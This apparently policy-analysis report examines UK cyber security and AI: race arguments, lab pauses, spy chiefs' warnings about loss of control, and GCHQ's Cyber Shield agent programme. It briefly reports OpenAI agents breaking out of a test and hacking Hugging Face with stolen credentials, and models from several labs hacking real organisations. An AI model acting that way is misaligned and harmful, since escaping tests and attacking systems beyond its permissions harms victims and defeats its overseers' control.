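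China denies hacking other countries. Its embassy in London called the accusations over the Electoral Commission fabricated and slanderous. A Chinese state cyber security centre claimed that the United States had invented the Volt Typhoon story, and in October 2025 Beijing accused America's National Security Agency of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time. But The Wall Street Journal, relying on accounts from American participants, reported that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the attacks on American infrastructure at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024. Governments rarely publish all the evidence behind an accusation, but they did publish technical details of Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, which let companies check their own networks for the same traces.

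These thefts support Keast-Butler's remark about data better than the competition to train AI does. Qian argues that China has no great advantage in training data, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content and Chinese companies have little incentive to share what they hold. But an intelligence service can combine an electoral register with stolen call records to find out where a dissident lives and whom they call, and AI makes that search much quicker.

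### Does a narrow window justify hurrying?

Keast-Butler ended by saying that "we must go as fast as we can, but with our eyes wide open". American officials have made the underlying argument more openly. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, who said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". The argument needs four premises:

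1. A lead in AI brings a large advantage in security.
2. The lead is small enough to lose.
3. China will keep going at the same speed whatever its rivals do.
4. Moving faster protects the lead without creating a greater danger.

The first premise is plausible for hacking, given how the best models performed in AISI's tests. The second fits models, where the lead is months, much better than it fits chips, where the lead is years. The third is doubtful if Chinese developers rely on copying, because slower American progress would give them less to copy.

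Critics mostly attack the fourth. In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, argued that the language of an AI race can be dangerous even if nobody is racing. A company or ministry that believes it is about to lose will be tempted to shorten its safety tests, and its rival may take the faster pace as proof that it must hurry too. Qian adds that no lead ever feels large enough. When she asked people in Washington how big a lead would be enough, none had a clear answer. After Kimi K3 appeared, Sacks used the race to argue that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation, although Kimi K3 did far worse than American models in the joint hacking tests.

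Defenders of the race language can reply that the rival is real, as Volt Typhoon's entry into American water systems shows, and that delay is also risky. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported a Five Eyes warning in June that AI was only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. If that is right, a defender who spends a year testing a new tool may suffer attacks that the tool would have stopped. Keast-Butler also attached a condition to speed, and much of what she asked for, such as passkeys and better protected supply chains, is not reckless.

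The reply works well for measures like those, but they would be justified even without a race. Capable open models will reach criminals within months whether or not China is catching up, and that is reason enough for a British hospital to update its computers. The reply works less well for AI agents that can change or disconnect a network, because a badly tested agent could cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. For these agents, "eyes wide open" would have to mean specific tests that nobody may skip to save time, and the lecture didn't name any.

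## Whether AI is unstoppable

Keast-Butler's advice to go as fast as possible assumes that AI will keep advancing whatever Britain does. Her word "unstoppable" could mean that nobody can halt AI development, or that companies and governments could halt it but won't, because each fears falling behind. It could also mean only that nobody can take back an ability once a developer has released it.

A government that thinks a halt to AI is impossible has no reason to negotiate one. A government that thinks competition is preventing a halt might seek an agreement among the competitors. If the problem is that a model can't be withdrawn once released, governments need to act before its release.

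The lecture mostly supports the reading about competition. Keast-Butler described an "ever faster pace of model releases" with "untold consequences", and she urged technology companies to drive advances with GCHQ "at the speed of the frontier". She gave no reason why the companies would be unable to stop. She also said that everyone has an "intergenerational duty" to harness and secure AI as it gains autonomy. That duty implies a choice about how to use and secure AI, but not about whether to build it.

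### Could anyone halt it?

Individual companies have paused training or releases several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused training for two weeks, Kahn (2026) reported. On 28 September, it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Governments can also intervene, as the United States did in June when it made Anthropic withdraw two models.

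These stops were short. By 1 December AISI had published its tests of the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Halting every leading developer at once would be much harder. In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, and said that all the leading laboratories would have to take part and prove that they had slowed down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the proposal was loosely modelled on the arms control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles.

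A halt to AI training would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles, which inspectors can count, because a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one serving customers. But satellite images can reveal where the large data centres are, as Epoch AI's study of Horinger showed, and only a handful of companies can afford to train the best models. A halt therefore seems possible in principle, though nobody yet has the means to enforce one.

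Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". In the same sentence he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He evidently thinks his own company could stop, so "infeasible" must refer to stopping everyone else.

### Will competitors slow down?

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him, but President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins",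 and China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the idea a "Cold War playbook".

On 30 November Anthropic went ahead alone and postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called the delay "substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public only 11 days earlier, and their price rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The delay clearly did not deter investors, though one day's trading doesn't prove that they liked it.

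The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that the true figure is probably slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic is delaying one training run while its research continues. The run will presumably benefit from what the researchers learn before it starts in January. Anthropic could still fall behind a rival in six weeks, so Amodei could be right that the delay is a sacrifice even if the world gains very little time.

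Anthropic also promised that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next. Such self-improvement has partly begun. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping.

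Amodei wants legislation to impose a longer wait of 60 to 90 days on the whole industry. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculates how much such a wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any person.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
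| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all office work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |

All the estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement does not independently confirm them, and Lifland says the figures for the longer wait are very uncertain. His estimates for the waiting periods also assume that developers keep waiting as AI research accelerates. But the modest results make sense, because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, while the newest one goes unused. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might give "an extra year or two", but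 by these estimates his proposed wait would gain far less than that.

The interpretation based on competition therefore still holds, although companies will make small sacrifices for safety, sometimes alone. None of the leading companies has yet dropped out of the AI race.

### What nobody can take back

Developers cannot recall an open-weight model once it is released, and attackers already use such models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can both let people publish any open model they like and prevent catastrophic misuse. American law alone would not control the release of these models, because Chinese laboratories lead in developing them.

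This is the best supported sense of "unstoppable" but also the narrowest. It applies only to abilities that are already public, not to models that nobody has trained yet. An old model can also do less damage as defenders fix the flaws it can exploit.

### The case for stopping

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They argue in their complaint that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable" (Boston 25 News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The groups want a court to ban each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). People could keep using current models.

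The groups can quote the companies' own warnings, so they don't need to prove that a disaster is coming. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. On 10 November Anthropic told America's financial regulator that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If a drug company said such things about a new pill, regulators would not let it sell the pill while it looked for an antidote.

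The groups make less sweeping legal claims, relying on California's law against unfair competition and accusing the companies of creating a public nuisance. Other plaintiffs have asked for narrower orders. Florida wants a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight other states want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Even if the groups won everything they asked for in San Francisco, the ruling would bind only five American companies.

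Lifland's plan tries to address that problem. He thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States cannot gain enough time by acting alone. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that America is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, America would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. The plan therefore doesn't depend on China's goodwill, but it needs an American president to agree to pause first. Even Lifland's organisation concedes in its July proposal that people can't prevent superintelligence altogether, but it argues that they could delay it until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

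The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks slowing down is not enough. He imagines someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 does not make the driver safe if he doesn't know where the edge is. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) revises the comparison and says that Anthropic's 14-day wait is more like slowing to 85.

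The comparison leaves out what a driver loses by stopping. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, point out that AI could produce new cures for diseases, which a slowdown would also postpone. They want the government to prepare the tools for a slowdown now and use them only if the risks turn out to be serious. That seems sensible as long as warning of those risks comes early enough, which Häggström doubts.

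Other critics distrust the companies. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said of Anthropic's June proposal that he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down". The AI Daily Brief reported that critics of the employees' statement suspected the companies of wanting rules that would protect them from competitors, and asked why they needed Washington to stop work that they could stop themselves. The statement answers that a company which stops alone falls behind. That is a fair answer, but Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic adds to the pressure it complains about. It wants to lead by example, so it has to stay near the front, and that encourages its rivals to go faster.

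### The case for relying on defence

The alternative is to leave AI development alone and improve defences as fast as possible. A court order in California would not delete open models from criminals' computers or update hospitals' software. Horne's forecast of AI-driven attacks on infrastructure concerns known flaws, many of which already have patches. RUSI notes that the NCSC's advice on AI-powered attacks is to improve the foundations of security now. A halt might even hurt defenders, who would lose access to better tools for finding and repairing flaws while attackers caught up with the last permitted model. Defence also doesn't depend on a treaty between Washington and Beijing, because a water company that replaces its old controllers is safer from every attacker with or without one.

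Nearly everything Keast-Butler asked of the public and businesses fits a defence-only approach, though neither she nor Horne has said that only defence helps. The approach is convincing for hacking with today's models, but much less so for biological weapons, because vaccines take far longer to make and distribute than software patches. It also offers limited protection against AI that escapes its developer's control. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, so there was no patch to install.

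Defenders also need time. A slowdown can provide it, as Anthropic did for its partners by holding back Mythos, but the delay is worth much less if nobody uses it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the pauses up to September were "a good first step", but that serious preventive controls "still seem to be missing". He wants slowdowns that follow predictable rules and can be verified by outsiders.

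### What MI5 and MI6 said later

In Keast-Butler's lecture, the threats come from states, terrorists and criminals. She mentioned AI's growing autonomy twice but never said that an AI system might itself become the adversary. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, raised that possibility on 13 October 2026. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports that, after discussing misuse, he turned to "the potential risks posed by AI itself". He called this the alignment problem, the field's name for the difficulty of making AI act as people intend. He took it seriously because, he said, humans have never faced an actor able to out-think them. This lack of precedent makes the danger hard to judge from experience, but does not show how likely it is.

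The AI Threat Assessment Centre, which McCallum announced in the same speech, will judge the dangers of AI. It is based at MI5's headquarters and draws on the National Crime Agency and the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ. McCallum said its assessments would "separate the bluster from the realities" (Khanna, 2026, *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*). The Arabic news site El Balad adds that AISI takes part and that MI5 already has similar centres for terrorism and state threats. The new centre will help rank the dangers and stop departments from issuing conflicting assessments. It has no power to slow AI, because the government will decide how to respond.

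McCallum gave more weight to biological weapons than to any other misuse of AI, although he said this threat had not yet materialised. MI5 has already caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack.

Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, spoke at the Doha Forum in Qatar on 5 December. Her warning of "potentially catastrophic risks", which headlines quoted, referred to AI that might speed up access to chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, attacks on infrastructure and the breaking of encryption. Associated Press' *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026) describes these as dangers from "rogue actors", so they are risks of misuse. Metreweli raised loss of control separately, calling recursive self-improvement "imminent" and saying that AI's abilities must not "surge beyond our ability to oversee or control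 them", according to LBC's *MI6 tracking ‘potentially catastrophic risks’ linked to AI*. METR's findings give "imminent" some support, but Amodei wrote that same week that AI cannot yet build its own successor without people.

Business Standard's *UK MI6 chief urges crisis hotlines to address 'unprecedented' AI danger* reports that Metreweli asked developers to let independent testers examine their models, to give priority to defences against AI, and to "keep a human at the decision point". She also proposed crisis hotlines with China and shared reporting of incidents. She contrasted AISI's annual budget of £80 million with the $2 trillion that companies worldwide spend on AI each year, according to Infostart's *A brit titkosszolgálat feje az MI miatt aggódik* (2026). The companies spend roughly 20,000 times as much. Her proposals would limit how companies build and use AI but would not halt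 it, whereas Keast-Butler mostly asked companies to cooperate and to secure what they make.

Later events may explain part of the difference. Between July and September, after Keast-Butler's lecture, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had hacked real organisations. But the agencies were already familiar with the risk of AI evading human control, which McCallum had raised in October 2025. Keast-Butler was also introducing a defence built on AI agents, which may have made her reluctant to dwell on agents that escape control.

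## The Cyber Shield programme: design, schedule, money and suppliers

Cyber Shield is a five-year programme to build a national system of AI agents that defend British networks and find weaknesses in them. According to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*, it is meant to protect energy, water, healthcare, transport and financial services. The Independent adds airlines and telecoms firms. By early December 2026 the programme had £60 million for its first phase, but the government had not said when any agents would start work.

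### From April to November 2026

At the CYBERUK conference on 22 April, Jarvis said the security tools that AI companies were selling were "highly valuable" for most businesses, but "off-the-shelf vendor solutions" would not be enough for critical infrastructure. So he asked the frontier AI companies to develop something new with the government. The government would contribute classified intelligence about attackers, and the companies speed and engineers. He promised a formal agenda "in due course".

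In May Keast-Butler disclosed that GCHQ had a blueprint but gave few details. The NCSC provided more on 7 July in a blog post by Peter Haigh and a capability director whom The Stack's *The UK wants AI agents running “national-level” cyber ops* identifies only as "Harry G." They described "red" agents that probe systems for weaknesses and "blue" agents that defend them. The NCSC would start with defenders in government and critical sectors, then move to products that companies could sell widely. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that the NCSC called this approach "test, iterate, scale" and gave no timeline.

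The NCSC's annual review of 3 November describes Cyber Shield as a five-year programme, techUK reports. If the five years began in 2026, they will end in 2031, though the programme could end with only some of the system's functions working. Some reports in May had said instead that the system should be running within five years. Digital Watch attributed that aim to Keast-Butler, but the text of her lecture gives no date.

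### The six functions

*NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* (Muncaster, 2026) and *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (Computer Weekly, 2026) both list the six functions that the NCSC says the shield needs.

| Function | What it would do | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable and explainable AI | Make safe changes to live systems and show the reasons for them | Needs research |
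| Federated agents | Work for their owners and cooperate securely with other organisations' agents | Not yet built |
| Automated discovery and repair | Find and fix flaws faster than people can | Discovery in pilots, but no fully autonomous repair |
| Shared detection | Let agents learn about an attack from agents elsewhere | Warnings to organisations, but no exchange between agents |
| National scanning | Check critical British internet addresses for exposed weaknesses | Exists in some form |
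| National blocking | Cut off known malicious sites and networks across the country | Exists in part |

The NCSC said some of these functions need "significant progress in research". The Record gives a definite status for only two of them. It reports that scanning already exists in some form and that fully autonomous repair does not. The other entries in the last column are inferences from the NCSC's current services and pilots.

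Scanning and blocking are furthest along because they need the least AI. Ordinary software can check an address against a list. Explaining a decision is much harder. A language model can give a reason for closing a connection, but researchers cannot yet be sure that this reason produced the decision. An engineer needs that assurance when deciding whether to give an agent access to a power station's controls.

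### Who owns an agent, and who commands it

Federation means that many organisations run their own agents under common rules, instead of one agency running them all. Email works this way. A hospital and a bank each run their own mail server and neither controls the other's, but they can exchange messages because both servers follow the same standards.

Under Cyber Shield, a water company would own the agents on its network. Computer Weekly reports that the agents would work within limits set by their owners, government bodies or regulators. For example, the company might let an agent lock an office worker's account but bar it from controlling the pumps.

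Accounts differ on who could command the agents during a national attack. Computer Weekly reports that agents could run national-level operations on behalf of the UK or act under the authority of individual organisations. Muncaster writes that they would run national-level operations under the control of individual organisations. If Computer Weekly is right, the NCSC might be able to direct agents inside a private network, whereas on Muncaster's account it could only ask the organisation that controls them.

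Suppose the NCSC wants everyone to disconnect from a hacked software supplier immediately, but a hospital knows that this would shut down its blood tests. Neither account explains who would have the final say. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which techUK says gives the government "powers to act", may partly settle this, but it had not yet become law in November.

### How agents could trust one another

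Suppose the hospital's agent sees an intruder connecting from a particular internet address and asks the water company's agent to block it. The water company's agent must check that the message came from the hospital and that nobody changed it on the way. The NCSC says the agents will need "trust infrastructure". The published accounts don't describe that infrastructure, but web browsers handle a similar problem with public key cryptography. The hospital's agent would sign the message with its private key, and anyone with the matching public key could check the signature. A trusted body, perhaps the NCSC, would certify which public key belongs to which organisation and cancel the certificate if someone stole the private key.

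A valid signature shows who sent a message, but not whether the message is true. An intruder who took over the hospital's agent could send correctly signed warnings about a harmless address, such as a payment service's. Any agent that acted on them automatically would cut its organisation off from the service.

The agents therefore also need rules about what each sender may ask for and how much evidence it must provide. The water company might block one address for an hour at the hospital's request alone, but wait for a second organisation to confirm the threat before blocking a whole network. Such checks would reduce the speed that is the main reason for using agents.

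The NCSC has good reasons to accept these complications. Operators know their own systems and remain responsible for them, and many would hesitate to let the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, control their networks. A single national controller would also be a very attractive target for attackers.

### Who builds it

The NCSC provides the core platform and the data, and industry builds the defensive tools, according to techUK's account of the annual review. A small British company could, for example, build an agent for hospital networks without gathering its own intelligence on Russian hackers. But a shared platform brings back some of the risk that federation is supposed to avoid, because a faulty update to the platform could affect every tool that relies on it.

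Jarvis made his April appeal to the frontier AI companies. By July the NCSC was also inviting academics, infrastructure operators and cyber security firms, according to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*. None of the main announcements names a supplier. By contrast, the government's new AI biosecurity laboratory will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

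In July the NCSC said it was working out how partners could join. Four months later techUK was still asking how its member companies could take part.

### Which department shares the programme

In July the NCSC's partner on the programme was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up later that month. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July, lists AISI's move to the Cabinet Office but does not mention cyber security. Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?* (2026) reports that cyber security is moving to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), citing an internal document that DSIT confirmed. techUK also names DCMS as the NCSC's partner, so DCMS now shares the programme.

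In September the government's website still listed the old department as the publisher of DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026).

The reorganisation separated work that belongs together. DCMS now shares responsibility for Cyber Shield, while AISI, whose tests show what the shield may have to withstand, is in the Cabinet Office. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, which comes under the Foreign Secretary. Tom Hollywood of the advisory firm DGA Group predicted that the reorganisation would slow policymaking and disperse expertise. There is no public evidence that it has delayed Cyber Shield, but a delay would be hard to spot because there is no published schedule.

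### The money

HM Treasury announced the £60 million on 24 October, four days before the Budget. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), this money covers only the "first phase". It includes a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and cyber security companies. The other £35 million is for everything else, including early work on a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out new products under a regulator's supervision.

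Several other sums are easy to confuse with it. The January figure comes from techUK's *Government sets out refreshed plans to strengthen public sector cyber security*, and the April figure comes from Jarvis's speech.

| Announced in 2026 | Amount | Purpose | Part of Cyber Shield? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | £210m | Cyber security of public bodies | No |
| April | £90m | Cyber resilience, including help for smaller businesses | No |
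| October | £60m | First phase of Cyber Shield | Yes |
| October | £70m | National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre | Separate, but related |
| October | £40m | National Agentic Security Unit, to investigate incidents with rogue agents | No |

Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, adds the funding for the shield and the NERV Centre to get £130 million. This is a reasonable total for AI cyber defence, but more than double the shield's own funding. The NERV Centre will be part of the NCSC and use AI to look for vulnerabilities across infrastructure and the economy, so its work will overlap with the shield's scanning. The Budget also lists £154 million for cyber defences, which may include some of the same money.

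The length of the first phase is not public, so the annual budget is unclear. The £60 million would provide £12 million a year if it were spread over all five years. If it covered only one year, the programme would cost £300 million over five years at the same rate. Either sum looks small for what Jarvis called a "generational endeavour". The same Budget gave AISI, which does not have to defend a country's networks, an extra £120 million.

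### Pilots and the missing problem book

No trial of red and blue agents working together on an operator's live network has become public. The closest is Project DROMOS, in which the NCSC uses frontier AI to look for vulnerabilities in government code. Its pilot found hundreds of potential issues, but techUK's summary lists it separately from Cyber Shield. The NCSC is also piloting a National Cyber Coordination Function with partners. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes tests of frontier models on government code in which a human expert stayed involved in "anything that mattered". These pilots provide some evidence about finding flaws, but little about autonomous repair or cooperation between agents from different organisations.

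NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026), the annual review's page on the programme, summarises the aim as "agentic detection, analysis and response". That sounds more like the work of blue agents than red ones. The NCSC may be leaving much of the search for flaws to DROMOS and the NERV Centre, but a one-line summary is weak evidence of that.

Researchers who want to help also need to know which questions to work on. British defence scientists have used problem books, which are lists of open problems for outside teams. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Newsletter* (2025) describes their use in a four-year research programme, due to end in March 2025, for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The programme's researchers were studying the strengths and limits of AI in cyber defence, including the difficulty of explaining a model's decisions. An NCSC problem book called "AI for Cyber Defence" does not appear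 to have come out by early December 2026. The six functions are therefore the nearest thing to a public research agenda, but they are much too broad for a university team to know where to start.

### How sovereign is it?

The NCSC calls Cyber Shield a "sovereign" capability. In the May lecture, Keast-Butler defined technological sovereignty as a nation's ability to shape its own digital future. She said it need not mean "made in the UK" if Britain carefully manages its supply chains, dependencies and data, according to The Stack's *GCHQ teases blueprint for agentic AI national cyber defense*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, sounded more cautious in October, saying "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas." The two positions are compatible because Narayan objected only to relying entirely on foreign technology, but his statement leaves open how much reliance is too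 much.

On 12 June, sixteen days after the lecture, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which showed how serious such a dependency can be. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's October article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Six days later the NCSC published its plan for a sovereign shield.

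Choosing suppliers carefully would not have prevented this, because Anthropic did not make the decision. A contract doesn't help much either if the supplier's government forbids the supplier to honour it.

The effect of a similar order on Cyber Shield would depend on where the models run. AI companies usually keep their best models on servers they control, and customers send requests over the internet. Agents that relied on this access would stop working as soon as the company cut it off. Firewalls would keep applying existing blocks and human security teams would keep working, but the agents would no longer read alerts or repair flaws. An agent that had taken a server offline for repair might not be able to bring it back. Every organisation using the same model would lose it at the same time, and attackers could learn of the loss from news reports.

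The models were unavailable for 19 days in June, which would be plenty of time for attackers who may soon need only hours to exploit a new flaw.

The damage would be smaller if the order affected only a company's newest models, as it did in June, because the agents could switch to an older model or to another company's. Switching might have little effect on code scanning, since many frontier and near-frontier models did this about equally well in the government's tests when used with the right design. But the shield has other jobs too, and on harder tasks the choice of model can matter a great deal, as the results on AISI's hardened network showed.

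A broader order would be much harder to work around. If the United States banned all American suppliers, having a second one would not help, and neither would using Google DeepMind, whose parent company is American. Jarvis noted that Anthropic is expanding its British operations to make room for 800 employees, but employing people in Britain would not exempt the company from American export law.

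Britain could keep open-weight models on its own computers as a backup that no foreign government could withdraw. The strongest are mostly Chinese, though, and a government worried about Chinese hacking would need to be confident that they had no hidden behaviour. Open-weight models are also less capable than the best closed ones, but one might still be good enough to keep basic monitoring going for three weeks.

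Britain could also ask Washington for a standing exemption for allied cyber defence. It is more likely than most countries to get one because it belongs to the Five Eyes alliance, but a later administration could cancel the exemption. In any case, the NCSC could require every tool on its platform to work with more than one model, and regularly hold exercises in which it switches off the main model. These exercises would be cheap and would show which tools still work without that model.

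A British frontier model would be the most complete solution, but the slowest and most expensive. The Budget added £60 million to the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies. In August the government opened four competitions under a £100 million procurement scheme, described in *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. One, run with the NCSC, is for technology that helps organisations test and control AI agents. This money could produce British tools that work with American models, but it is far too little to replace those models.

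The industry disagrees about how much British ownership matters. UKAI, a trade body for British AI firms, warned that the country risks "becoming a vassal state", according to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026). techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) says procurement schemes should judge companies on what they build, whom they employ and what they invest in Britain, which it sums up as "British outcomes, not British origins". That is a sensible test of whether public spending creates jobs, but during an export ban the supplier's origin is what matters.

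If Cyber Shield uses American models, Britain will control the platform, the data and the agents' rules, but not the models that do the reasoning. That could still count as sovereignty by Keast-Butler's definition, provided the system can keep working if it loses a model.

### Objections from the industry

Most of the specialists who commented on the July plan work for companies that sell security products, and some of their objections match what they sell. The head of a mobile security company, for example, worried that the shield would neglect mobile devices. But public evidence supports several of the other criticisms.

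**Old systems.** *UK cyber agency plans AI shield for critical networks* (Lagonsin, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who asked how agents could repair networks whose owners can't manage routine updates. He cited the National Audit Office's finding that nearly a third of government IT is legacy technology, with no fully funded plans to fix half of the vulnerable systems. Some infrastructure operators don't know everything that is connected to their networks, and an agent can't repair a device it hasn't been told about. Routers between office computers and industrial equipment often go without updates because neither side's team thinks updating them is its job.

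The NCSC largely concedes the point. In its July post, it acknowledged that many attacks succeed because of outdated systems, late updates and weak controls. According to techUK, it also accepted in its annual review that automated repair cannot fix insecure foundations, which it compared to the Leaning Tower of Pisa. The government admitted in January that it would miss its target of making all public bodies resilient to known attack methods by 2030. The £210 million it announced then partly answers Krell's complaint that the basics lack funding, but it also has to pay for new staff, shared services and incident response.

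Michael Jepson of the security firm CybaVerse argued that many organisations are breached through weak passwords and careless settings, which an AI agent would not flag. His argument is less convincing after the attacks of autumn 2026, in which criminals' agents mostly got in through those weaknesses. If an attacker's agent can find a factory-set password, a defender's agent should be able to find it too. But someone still has to change the password, and on an old machine that may mean stopping a production line.

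Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio warned that public bodies and infrastructure operators may struggle to keep paying for AI on this scale. As a very rough guide, GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on the hardened network in AISI's December tests cost a median of $168 each, so running one such test a day would cost about $61,000 a year for the model alone. That would be a negligible expense for a large electricity company but a noticeable one for a small council.

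The NCSC plans to test the tools with a few partners and then move to "commercially-scalable solutions". This suggests organisations will eventually buy the tools themselves, but the published plans don't say who will pay for organisations that can't afford them. The NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from defensive AI, while those with old technology and little money fall behind and become more attractive targets. Without subsidies, Cyber Shield could widen that gap.

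**Data sharing.** Pete Luban of the security company AttackIQ thinks the biggest challenge will be getting government, infrastructure operators and private companies to share intelligence that the others can trust and use. A company may hesitate to reveal a weakness because it worries about its regulator, its customers or a lawsuit. It may also hesitate because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, which can have reasons to keep a software flaw secret.

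Federation partly addresses organisations' concerns about sharing data, because each keeps its own agents and could share a warning without opening its whole network. But the NCSC also wants to analyse combined data to see how exposed the country is, which requires organisations to hand some over. Clear limits on how GCHQ and regulators may use the data would probably reassure them more than better encryption would.

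Haigh expects open models comparable to the Astra models during 2027, while Cyber Shield may run until 2031. The NCSC plans to address this gap by starting where new tools will have "the greatest and quickest impact", so some parts could arrive years before the rest. Stan noted that in October the Treasury still gave no deployment date and did not say how far the tools would act without human oversight.

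## Scanning, warning and blocking across the whole country

Two of Cyber Shield's six functions, national scanning and national blocking, can build on services that the NCSC already runs and began launching in 2016 under the name Active Cyber Defence. These services deal with commodity attacks, which are cheap, mostly automated attacks that criminals aim at huge numbers of people. Other NCSC teams handle skilled state hackers. The British programme is purely defensive, although some Americans use "active cyber defence" to include hacking the attacker back.

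### Scanning for exposed systems

In November 2022 the NCSC announced that it was scanning internet-connected systems hosted in Britain. According to TechRadar's *The UK government is scanning all of the country's internet connections*, Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, said good decisions about cyber security needed reliable data.

The scanner contacts a server much as a web browser would. It might request the login page and find a line showing that the server runs version 4 of a program. If version 4 has a known flaw that version 5 corrects, the NCSC records the server as vulnerable. It repeats the request regularly to see when the owner has updated the program. The results show the country's exposed flaws and how quickly people fix them. The scanner can't see machines that can't be reached from the internet, and a version number can mislead, because some suppliers correct a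 flaw without changing the number.

Scanning for vulnerabilities helps only if somebody tells the owners of the affected systems what was found. Netcraft's *A Decade of Proactive Protection* (2026) describes a service that the company began running for the NCSC this year. The service confirms a vulnerability, then uses Netcraft's contacts among internet companies to reach owners who have not signed up for warnings.

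Some evidence suggests that such messages work when somebody follows them up. DSIT's *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession* describes a separate monitoring service for public bodies, which sends clear instructions and tracks each problem until it is solved. The average time to fix serious weaknesses in public bodies' domain records fell from nearly two months to eight days, and the backlog fell by 75%. Private companies may respond more slowly, since they don't answer to ministers.

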